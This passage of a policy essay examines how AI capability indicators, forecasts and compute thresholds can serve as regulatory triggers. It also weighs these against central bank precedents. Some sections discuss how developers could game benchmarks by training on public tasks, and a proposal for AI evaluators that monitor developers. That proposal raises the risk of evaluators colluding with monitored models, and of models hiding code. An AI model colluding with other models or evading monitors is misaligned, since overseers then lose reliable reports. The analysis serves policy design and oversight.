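A relative gap like this can grow without anyone losing a job. If employment in the exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment in the comparison group rose from 100 to 123, the gap would be 19 percent. The cause is also uncertain. Most jobs that AI can do are done at a computer, so many can also be done from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners for remote jobs because beginners are harder to train remotely. Either AI or remote work could therefore produce a gap in roughly the same occupations, so the gap alone does little to show which is responsible. Comparing exposed jobs that people do in an office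 with equally exposed jobs that they do from home would help. If AI is the cause, the gap should appear in both.

Unemployment among recent graduates hasn't spiked either. Some of the young people missing from exposed jobs may have found other work, perhaps at lower pay, or stayed in education. AI could therefore have caused a real gap without many more people needing unemployment benefits. But the graduate figures don't rule out a problem, because they don't count people who give up looking for work as unemployed.

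The existing American triggers would largely miss these workers. Someone who has never had a job generally can't claim unemployment benefits, so a collapse in entry-level hiring would barely move the insured unemployment rate, and extended benefits would do nothing for the people it affected. A government could borrow the two stages of the Bangladesh scheme. A widening gap among young workers could release money for faster claims systems, job-search help and better surveys, which would be useful even if remote work had caused the gap. Cash could then depend on evidence of need, such as unemployment, falling participation or long searches for a first job.

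### Investments that depend on AGI

Private investors have tried to tie much larger sums to AI's progress. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In December 2024, press reports said the companies had also agreed on a test that defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A court could judge this more easily than general intelligence, but the test measures commercial success rather than capability.

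In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified one, while its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 regardless. In April 2026 the companies removed this condition from the revenue share. OpenAI would keep paying until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of what its technology could do.

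The change came at a good time for both companies, because less than five months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and years of revenue would have depended on its decision. The panel might have had to choose which of Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores to count.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI, announced in February 2026, was also partly conditional. Amazon committed $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. According to press reports, either a stock-market listing or AGI could satisfy them. A listing has a public date, but someone would have to define AGI and judge whether it had been reached.

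An indicator must be specified more fully in a contract than in a policy, because one side loses money whenever the other gains it. Each side will look for a reading of the terms that suits it, and a court or arbitrator may have to choose. The parties therefore need to specify the exact version of the test, who runs it, on what date, and what happens if the tester revises it or stops publishing. Suppose a payment fell due when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a time horizon of 150 minutes. METR's old testing software put the model below that level and its new software put it above, so the investor and the developer could each have cited a METR result in their favor.

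A minister can work with that uncertainty because she can read both results, ask METR which is better and change her mind next year, without having to make a $35 billion payment in the meantime. Automatic benefits are closer to a contract, since people who qualify have a legal claim to the money. This is a good reason to base these benefits on long-running official statistics and to use newer AI measures for decisions that officials can revisit.

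### Research and computing budgets

Governments usually fund research through fixed budgets and multi-year grants. No prominent public programme for AI research or computing appears to raise or cut its spending automatically when an AI indicator moves. This fits RAND's advice to fund research continuously whatever the timeline.

An indicator may also stop being useful before a grant ends. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. If a five-year grant paid more as scores on one of these benchmarks rose, the scores could level off with three years of the grant left.

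Stopping and restarting funding is expensive mainly because staff leave and have to be replaced. Suppose a government pays $20 million a year for a team of 100 researchers and suspends the funding for one year because AI progress seems to have slowed. If 40 researchers leave and each replacement costs $200,000 to recruit and train, rebuilding the team costs $8 million and reduces the net saving to $12 million. The government also loses 100 researcher-years of work during the pause and perhaps another 40 while the new staff learn the job, which together would have cost $28 million at the original rate.

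Computing power is easier to scale, because a government can rent it by the month. A public programme could keep its researchers on steady funding and let an indicator release extra computing time, for example when a new model shows a dangerous ability that outside scientists need to study. The Red Cross fund in Bangladesh already divides its money this way. It pays for stocks and training every year, so volunteers are ready to use the larger sum when a flood forecast releases it.

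## Why do indicators and thresholds stop working?

A trigger that releases money or imposes a duty is useful only if its indicator means the same thing next year as it does today. The meaning of AI indicators has already shifted because testers have changed their tasks, forecasters have moved their dates, and the US government has redefined a term that others use for a dangerous level of capability. Developers may also change their behaviour once a measure has consequences for them, which is harder to detect.

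### When the measurement changes

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, scoring errors and loopholes. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had no rigid criteria for choosing the new tasks, and thinks their mix of difficulty probably differs slightly from that of the old ones.

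In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves used to calculate time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50 percent only near the longest ones. A curve that is too shallow reaches 50 percent too late, which makes the horizon too long. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier models' horizons less.

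The US Census Bureau's measure of AI adoption jumped when the Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, which also covers work such as marketing and finance. Measured adoption rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent with the new question, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. Ramp, which sells spending software, puts the new figure at 18 percent in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Adoption then stayed between 17 and 20 percent until early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The new wording therefore raised the figure by about 7 percentage points, more than twice the 3-point range of the next five months.

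The table shows how these changes would have affected some invented fixed thresholds. The model in the third row, which receives the largest correction, is also invented.

| Quantity | Before | After | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's time horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 3 hours | Crossed |
| GPT-4's time horizon (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 5 minutes | Uncrossed |
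| A recent model's time horizon, March correction | 15 hours | 12 hours | 13 hours | Uncrossed |
| US firms using AI | 10% | 17% | 15% | Crossed |

Even when the survey question stays the same, the adoption figure depends on how statisticians count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year. Weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to 32 percent. A rule that took effect "when a quarter of American business uses AI" would have applied only under the weighted count.

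Better performance can lower a time horizon. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons, counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50 percent horizon fell because the curve fitted to the results became steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks. A developer could therefore bring a model back under a trigger set at a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours by fixing its mistakes on easy tasks.

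The main way to repair a break in an indicator is to run the old and new versions of the test side by side. METR measured 14 of its 33 models on both its old and new task suites. It also ran three of them on the new tasks with both its old and new testing software. The o3 model's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, so the rise from its original 94 minutes came mostly from the change in tasks. This overlap requires extra testing, and testers have to do it while the old models are still available. METR had to test an early GPT-4 and o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew them.

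A single overlap between an old measure and a new one may not be enough to convert a threshold. Suppose a government had set a trigger at 15 percent adoption under the old Census question. The new question raised the reading by 7 points, or a factor of 1.7. Adding 7 points would put the new trigger at 22 percent, while multiplying by 1.7 would put it at 25.5 percent. To choose between them, the Bureau would need answers to both questions at several levels of adoption, for instance from different industries.

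### When the forecast moves

Some rules depend on when forecasters expect something to happen. In August 2025, the median date on Metaculus for the first "weakly general AI" was April 2027. By July 2026, 11 months later, it had slipped 16 months to August 2028. Other forecasters moved their dates earlier, including Kokotajlo and colleagues, who by November expected fully automated AI research in 2027.

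These forecasts concern different events. The Metaculus question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a strict conversational Turing test and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The forecast date could move later because nobody has run those tests, even if AI is improving faster than forecasters expected.

Suppose a rule requires an agency to start building an inspection regime 18 months before the Metaculus median. In August 2025, the start date would have been October 2025. By July 2026, it would have moved to February 2027, and an agency that followed the rule literally would have suspended its new inspectors' work for seven months. If the rule had used Kokotajlo and colleagues' November forecast, the agency would already have been late.

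Survey dates are even less stable. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A government that planned to begin retraining workers 20 years before the median date would start in 2027 if it used the question about tasks and in 2096 if it used the one about labour. Changing how a survey presents the same question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

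A change in how an indicator is measured can also change a forecast. On METR's old task suite, time horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, or grown about tenfold a year, while on the new suite they had doubled every 89 days, or grown about 17-fold a year. A forecaster extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 to a 160-hour horizon would have expected it 18 months after that model's release with the old suite and 14 months after with the new one. The long-run trend did not show this change. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because METR had no new results for the oldest models and reused their old values.

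An agency can make a date-based rule steadier by making it easier to start than to stop. It could begin work when any of several respected forecasts puts the event within 18 months, and stop only if all of them put it more than three years away at two reviews in a row. Under this rule, the agency in the example would have started in October 2025 and kept going in July 2026, when the Metaculus date was 25 months away. But it may pay inspectors for years before it needs them, and one unusually early forecast can start the programme.

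### When people respond

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. A year later the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can't reliably predict what will happen under another, because people adapt to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

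Researchers estimated how capability rises with training compute mostly from models that companies trained before any law set a compute threshold. A developer near a legal threshold now has a reason to improve its models through better data, distillation or longer reasoning rather than more training compute. If many developers do this, a model just below the threshold will be more capable than those estimates predict.

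Benchmarks have a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the frontier models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original data contained only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so a developer could train a model on material about three of them. If that turned three failures into successes, the model's success rate in that range would rise by 21 percentage points. The post says a developer could do this by accident, but it doesn't show that any developer has done it.

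METR's own check shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has been trained on a test's public tasks. When METR removed these tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the suite, most models' time horizons changed by no more than a tenth, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Training on the public tasks would produce a drop like this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and almost all of the difference came from a few research tasks of a kind that the model generally does well. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Keeping more tasks private would reduce the opportunity for gaming, but outsiders could then check less of the test.

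Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of such responses in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A prediction is performatively stable if it is still the best one after people have responded to it. In symbols, a stable prediction θ* satisfies

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ*)

where D(θ*) is the distribution of outcomes after people respond to θ*, z is one of those outcomes, ℓ is the penalty for predicting θ when z happens, and E is the average. If the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome. A stable forecast is then simply one that causes the average outcome it predicts.

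Suppose 40 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP next year if developers ignored the law. The regulator forecasts the number and hires inspectors in proportion, so a higher forecast means stricter supervision. For every ten models in the forecast, six developers reduce their training runs to just below the threshold. If f is the forecast, the actual number is

n = 40 − 0.6f

A forecast of 40 leads to only 16 models. If the regulator then uses each year's result as the next year's forecast, and conditions are otherwise the same, the next results are about 30, 22 and 27, and the numbers gradually settle at 25. A forecast of 25 is stable because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated revision settles in this way under certain conditions, including that people's response isn't too strong. If every model in the forecast led one developer to cut its run, the number would alternate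 between 0 and 40.

At the stable point, the regulator's forecast is perfectly accurate, but 15 models that are almost as capable as the ones it supervises go unsupervised. Economists call this clustering just below a threshold "bunching". A developer that cut a training run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would give up a quarter of the run's compute. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the developer could make up the loss in about three months.

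Bunching happens elsewhere. French firms take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many firms stop at 49. Whether AI developers bunch below compute thresholds is not yet known. Inflection-2.5, at about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is roughly where a bunched model would be, but it came out more than a year before the EU's duties applied, and one model could be there by chance. Compute estimates can also be off by a factor of two, which is too imprecise to separate models just below the threshold from those just above it.

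Regulators could check whether developers are keeping models just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by requiring a brief compute report from, say, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and leaving the demanding duties at 10²⁵. The reports would show any cluster of models between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. More small developers would have to file reports, although they already need to calculate their compute to know whether the law covers them.

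A forecast can also come true because people act on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. Chip companies came to treat his forecast as a schedule. From the 1990s they published joint roadmaps that showed suppliers what each new generation of chips would require and when. A company that planned for slower progress risked losing customers to its rivals.

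Moore's law was accurate partly because companies believed it and spent enough to keep up. Forecasts of AI compute may hold for a similar reason, because developers order chips years ahead in the expectation that competitors will train larger models. A regulator can rely on the trend while that spending continues, but a loss of confidence could end it faster than one would expect from the smooth historical curve. This is why it is useful to track spending plans and chip orders alongside compute.

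### When the words change

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. The order, as published in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning federal law already gives "artificial intelligence".

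Suppose an agency planned to inspect any company that develops superintelligence. Under the researchers' definition, the rule might not yet apply to anyone, but under the order's definition it would probably apply to a company that makes spam filters. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) argues that if every AI system is already superintelligence, the word can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks.

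The order's legal effect is much narrower than this example suggests. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an American law firm's analysis, explains that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies, and doesn't require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which Congress would have to pass. A broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under every law that uses the current one.

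A law that contains its own definition is better protected. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill proposed in September, defines artificial superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version in which this part of the definition covers only AI that exceeds people across "most domains". An AI system that matched people in a third of all domains might be illegal under the first wording, but it would be legal under the second unless it could also destroy or disempower humanity. Someone could argue that the best existing models already meet the first definition.

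New terminology can also make a data series misleading. In The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump says the Securities and Exchange Commission will soon require companies to use the term "super intelligence", though neither the Commission nor the White House had given details. If that happened, an analyst who measured interest in AI by counting "artificial intelligence" in company filings would see the count collapse even if interest had not changed. An analyst who knew about the change could avoid this by searching for both terms.

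Companies can revise the wording of their own thresholds too. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain people make and use them. According to Bello, the company acknowledged in April that Claude Opus 4.7 already met this threshold "under a very literal reading", but said the model didn't pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. This may have been a sensible correction of loose wording, but a company that wanted to avoid an inconvenient result would do the same.

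The two cases would be easier to tell apart if the company numbered and dated each version of its definitions. For the first few models after a change, it would also publish its verdict under both the old and the new wording. However, it might then have to announce that a model has crossed a threshold when it considers the crossing meaningless, and some of the public would take the announcement for a real alarm.

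Even when a threshold's wording stays the same, evaluators can reach opposite conclusions if it doesn't specify a test. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for self-replication. Bello notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Such disagreement would be a serious problem for a proposal, backed by leaders from 29 countries and the European Commission, to have an international institution convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. Those governments would first have to agree on who runs the test and what result counts as crossing a threshold.

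### Revising a threshold

A rule that depends on METR's measurements can name a version, since METR publishes the results of its original and enlarged suites separately, with the data. The rule would also need to specify the date and the method of analysis, because the March correction changed results that kept the label 1.1. But a frozen version goes out of date. Suite 1.1 was nearly saturated within weeks, so a rule tied to it would soon have been unable to distinguish the strongest models.

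A relative threshold compares a model with a reference model, which testers can measure again whenever they change the test. This cancels out the change only if it affects both models' results by the same proportion. Suppose a duty applies to any model with at least twice GPT-5's time horizon. On METR's old suite, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes and GPT-5's was 138, a ratio of 2.1, so the duty would apply. On the new suite, their horizons were 320 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 1.5, so it would not.

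A decision based on several indicators is less vulnerable to one of them failing. Suppose each of three indicators has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real danger. If they are independent and the response requires at least two of them, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3 percent and the chance of detection rises to about 90 percent. Sarma and colleagues also prefer to compare several imperfect signals rather than look for one definitive measure. Three measurements are more expensive than one, and the response must sometimes wait for a second indicator to confirm the first. If all three rely on the same benchmark scores, the second and third add almost no protection.

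Scheduled reviews are the usual remedy for slower changes, but the schedule has to allow for the time a review takes. If a regulator reviews a threshold every year and needs four months to consult and publish, each new version is based on evidence that is four months old when it takes effect and 16 months old when the next version replaces it. At a doubling time of four months, time horizons would grow 16-fold over those 16 months. If the regulator reviewed the threshold every three months and took one month each time, the growth would be only twofold, but the regulator would need permanent staff and developers would have less certainty about the rules.

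An expiry date puts pressure on the regulator to finish its review, because the old threshold stops applying whether or not a new one is ready. Lawmakers must decide what happens if the regulator misses the date. If the duties lapse, developers that dislike them gain by delaying the review. If the duties automatically extend to smaller models, developers have a reason to help finish the review on time. But an understaffed regulator could still miss the date, which would impose expensive obligations on companies whose models are harmless.

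## Should a trigger act by itself or call for a judgement?

A trigger that acts by itself can burden harmless companies, for example when a rule takes effect because an understaffed regulator missed a deadline. Officials who reviewed each case first would spare those companies, but they could also delay a decision until it was too late to help. Economists call this the choice between rules and discretion, and have argued about it for decades, mostly over interest rates.

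### The case for automatic triggers

The people who set a trigger face less pressure than the people who later have to act on it, even when they are the same people. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that declares it will never build flood defences on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will move in. Once families live there, protecting them is the better choice. People can foresee this, so they build houses there anyway. A promise to pause AI development has a similar weakness when it is made before the model exists, because it becomes harder to keep once rivals are close behind. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it faced that kind of competition.

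Pressure can reverse a decision without changing the evidence. In the earlier example, acting cost the official $20 billion and prevented a loss of $50 billion, so she acted when her estimate of the danger passed 40 percent. If lobbying makes the precaution feel like a cost of $30 billion, her threshold rises to 60 percent. Her estimate after the signal is still 57 percent, so she now waits.

Automatic triggers are also predictable. A developer that knows which result will trigger an inspection can plan for it, and has less reason to spend money lobbying officials for an exception.

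Automatic triggers also save time. During the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, Transformer warned that if legislators waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took 24 months to pass a law, they might be too late. With a doubling time of four months, time horizons would grow 64-fold over that period. But Transformer also argued that it was premature to write specific thresholds into law, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to test for. It favoured a law that required companies to write and keep their own commitments. That would deter broken promises, though companies could still choose thresholds they didn't expect to reach soon.

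### RAND's objection to tripwires

Sarma and colleagues give three reasons for caution about automatic triggers. Capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what results mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They also cite the milestones that AI systems have already passed, which did little to change policy.

This record is weak evidence against triggers, because those milestones generally had no response attached to them. Officials who were free to judge each milestone as it came usually did little, as supporters of automatic triggers would also expect. Better evidence against triggers would be a government that had set a trigger level and a response, then either ignored the trigger when the level was reached or regretted acting on it.

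Company policies are the closest to such cases, and their record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards when they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Companies have been less reliable in keeping commitments to stop work. Anthropic withdrew its pledge, and OpenAI continued some work on Astra despite a duty to halt development. Companies seem more likely to keep a commitment when the response demands little of them, so a demanding response probably needs someone outside the company to enforce it.

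The history of the MMLU benchmark supports RAND's point that thresholds are hard to specify. When researchers introduced it in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. Suppose a government had promised to halt all frontier training once a model reached 85 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, so the government would have halted training because of a knowledge test that was a poor measure of danger. If it had promised to begin outside testing at 85 percent instead, the poorly chosen threshold would have done little harm and perhaps some good.

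Sarma and colleagues add that the harms of premature regulation are easy to overlook. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and it can hold back open-source projects and defensive tools. Nobody can count the research it prevents. A review lets someone consider these harms before a restriction takes effect.

In the official's example, the signal had a 20 percent chance of giving a correct warning and a 15 percent chance of giving a false alarm. A review that recognised every false alarm would save $20 billion in 15 percent of cases, or $3 billion on average. But each time the reviewers wrongly decided to wait, the government would lose $50 billion instead of spending $20 billion. The review would still be worthwhile if they made that mistake in fewer than half of the cases where the warning was correct. If the danger would cause a loss of $200 billion,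 they would have to make it in fewer than one in 12 of those cases. Automatic action therefore makes most sense where a miss would cost much more than a false alarm.

### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

Central banks have tested the alternatives in public. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until at least mid-2013. It later pushed the date back to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions, including an unemployment rate of 6.5 percent.

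The Bank of England followed in August 2013, when British unemployment had been around 8 percent for four years. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) announced that the Monetary Policy Committee intended not to raise its main interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. The paper called 7 percent a "threshold" and not a "trigger", because reaching it would lead the committee to reassess the economy without automatically raising the rate. The committee chose unemployment partly because it is less volatile than some alternatives, statisticians seldom revise it much, and the public understands it, advantages that METR's time horizon lacks.

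The promise also had three exceptions, which the Bank called knockouts. It would lapse if the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5 percent in 18 to 24 months, or if expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer well anchored. The Bank's separate Financial Policy Committee could also end it by judging that low rates posed a threat to financial stability that regulators couldn't otherwise contain.

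The Bank of England's original central estimate of when unemployment would reach 7 percent was about two and a half years too late. Its *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) gave about an even chance of this happening by the third quarter of 2016. By November the Bank saw a two-in-five chance of it happening by the end of 2014, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. In December, *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), from the OBR, Britain's independent budget forecaster, put the date in the second quarter of 2015. Unemployment fell below 7 percent in February 2014.

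The Bank had expected workers to become more productive as the economy recovered. Instead, employers mostly hired more people, and employment rose by almost half a million in about six months. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) contains the review that the threshold triggered. The committee found that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1 to 1.5 percent of national output, and that unemployment could probably fall to 6 to 6.5 percent in the medium term. Inflation had already dropped to the 2 percent target. The committee kept interest rates at 0.5 percent and issued new guidance that any rises would be gradual. In May, the Bank of England (2014) confirmed that the old guidance no longer applied, and still saw room for the economy to recover further before a rate rise.

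An automatic rise would have come too early, by the Bank's own estimates. Unemployment had reached the chosen level for a different reason than the committee expected, so it no longer indicated what the committee wanted to know. This strongly supports using a review when the link between an indicator and the underlying condition is uncertain, as it is for most AI measures.

But the Bank needed almost no lead time, because its committee met every month and could change the interest rate immediately. An AI regulator may need longer to act. A regulator that took the forecast date of 2016 as its deadline for building an inspection regime would have been more than two years late. The committee had also limited its own discretion by promising not to raise the rate before unemployment reached 7 percent unless an exception applied. An AI rule could similarly forbid a model's release until it passes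 certain tests, and then require a judgement about whether passing them is enough.

### Acting on a forecast of harm

Under one of the Bank's exceptions, the promise would lapse if high inflation was forecast to be more likely than not. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a similar trigger for AI disasters. Abaluck argues that the capabilities named in if-then commitments like Karnofsky's may be poor indicators of danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody was measuring.

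AI models would make most of the forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would build several "evaluators" from leading models and give them read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer continued with its plans. Superforecasters would also make estimates, though less often, until the evaluators had proved as accurate as they were.

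Each question would be worded as precisely as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI gives outside developers general access to a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The disaster is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

A fixed rule would combine the forecasts into one figure, for instance by taking the highest risk. If that figure crossed a threshold, the most natural response would be to pause frontier development for a thorough audit. Development would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a set period. Abaluck thinks a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action, but leaves the choice of threshold to separate analysis.

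Evaluators might collude with the models they monitor. To reduce this risk, the agency would draw its evaluators from different sources and hide their identities from the developers. Any sign of communication between an evaluator and a monitored model would bring harsh regulatory action. The evaluators would run without outgoing network access and release only probabilities, along with sealed explanations for the regulator. These measures would make collusion harder, but the evaluators could still share blind spots, because few companies make suitable models, and those companies train them on much of the same text.

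The forecasts could also be poorly calibrated, meaning that events given a 10 percent chance happen much more or less often than that. Abaluck would first test the evaluators on more common events, such as release dates, benchmark scores of unreleased models and small security incidents. On public forecasting questions, the best models now appear about as accurate as the median member of the public, but less accurate than superforecasters. That comparison is indirect because people answered only a set of questions from July 2024, which Abaluck had to link to later sets using models tested in both periods.

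Good results on common events may not carry over to disasters. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk of a disaster at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent. After ten years without a disaster, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 2.6 to 1. Superforecasters may not be a reliable check either. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the other forecasters did, and did so again in the second year.

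A pause would also make some errors impossible to detect. A forecast of what will happen if a company releases a model can be checked only if the company releases it. The most alarming forecasts would prevent the release, so nobody would find out whether they were false alarms. The agency would have to judge the evaluators mainly by their less alarming forecasts.

Still, the access Abaluck proposes would be valuable even without an automatic pause. While Anthropic was deciding whether it had crossed its threshold, an agency with such access could have questioned the company's private estimate that its research had accelerated by just under a factor of 2.

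### Deadlines and explanations

A trigger can call for a regulator's judgement and set a deadline for it. For example, the regulator might have 30 days to respond to a worrying test result before a default action takes effect. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 19 percent during the review, which is a small increase to accept in exchange for catching a faulty test.

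The choice of default determines who benefits if the regulator is slow. American drug regulation uses two defaults. A company can generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer begin limited trials unless it objected, but require explicit approval before the developer published a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

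Another design is "comply or explain", which Britain uses for the governance of large listed companies. A company follows the code or publicly explains why it hasn't. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to halt Astra's development in August or explain why it was departing from its framework. That would have made OpenAI's narrow reading of the duty to halt easier to challenge. But shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can sell their shares or vote against its directors. Most people at risk from an AI model have no such power, so a regulator would need the authority to reject a poor explanation.

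### Escalating AI incidents

Some rules can sort cases quickly and leave the response to people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. Assessors would "escalate" an incident that needs international coordination, send an "alert" about one that calls for shared information or support, and "discard" the rest.

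The assessors first ask whether the incident falls within the system's scope and whether AI contributed to it. They then immediately escalate three kinds of incident, even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. For other incidents, they consider related cases, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

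The immediate triggers address a weakness in existing law. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53 treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with the model. Health authorities avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

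The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. In one escalated case, users prompted xAI's model Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might count as a minor incident, so the harm became clear only when the team assessed them together. Escalation normally required an incident to reach the fourth of five severity levels in at least one category. Neither the Grok case nor one about psychological harm from chatbots did, so the team apparently had to use judgement to escalate them.

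An authority following a rigid rule could also discard a serious warning. The team discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An authority might still want to investigate such a case, especially while the evidence was incomplete. The trial shows where the criteria are ambiguous, but it can't show how often they would fail, because the same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and classified them.

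For ongoing harms with no clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring changes from a normal level. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A regulator could demand an investigation if that share rose above an agreed level, say 0.1 percent, for several weeks. Companies would first need to define and count these signs in the same way.

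### Who verifies the trigger?

These designs also differ in who measures the indicator and who can dispute the result.

| Design | Who supplies the evidence | Who decides whether to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger in law | A tester or statistical office that the law names | The law, with courts settling disputes |
| Abaluck's proposal | AI evaluators and superforecasters, using developers' records | The agency, under a fixed rule, with audits of the records |
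| Bank of England's guidance | Government statisticians and the Bank's forecasters | The Bank's committees |
| Deadline with a default | The developer or an outside tester | The regulator, unless it misses the deadline |
| Comply or explain | The developer | The developer, subject to any power to reject its explanation |
| Incident escalation | Mostly the developer | The authority that receives the report |

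An automatic trigger needs the most reliable evidence, because no official can stop the response if the measurement is wrong. Most of the AI designs depend on information from developers, who have little reason to report bad news promptly. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue for mandatory reporting. Abaluck adds audits and criminal penalties for companies that conceal information, but accepts that regulators probably can't completely stop models from hiding code.

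### Preparing officials to judge

A trigger that calls for a judgement also needs officials who can use a forecast quickly. In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition to practise this. Its forecasters wrote five forecasts covering the next 18 to 24 months, on subjects including G20 decisions on autonomous weapons, changes in the British finance and IT workforces, and the risk of an AI market bubble. Entrants chose a forecast and wrote a few pages of advice for a particular political leader, with options, their costs and risks, and a recommendation. Judges with experience in fields such as national security and energy graded the 29 entries.

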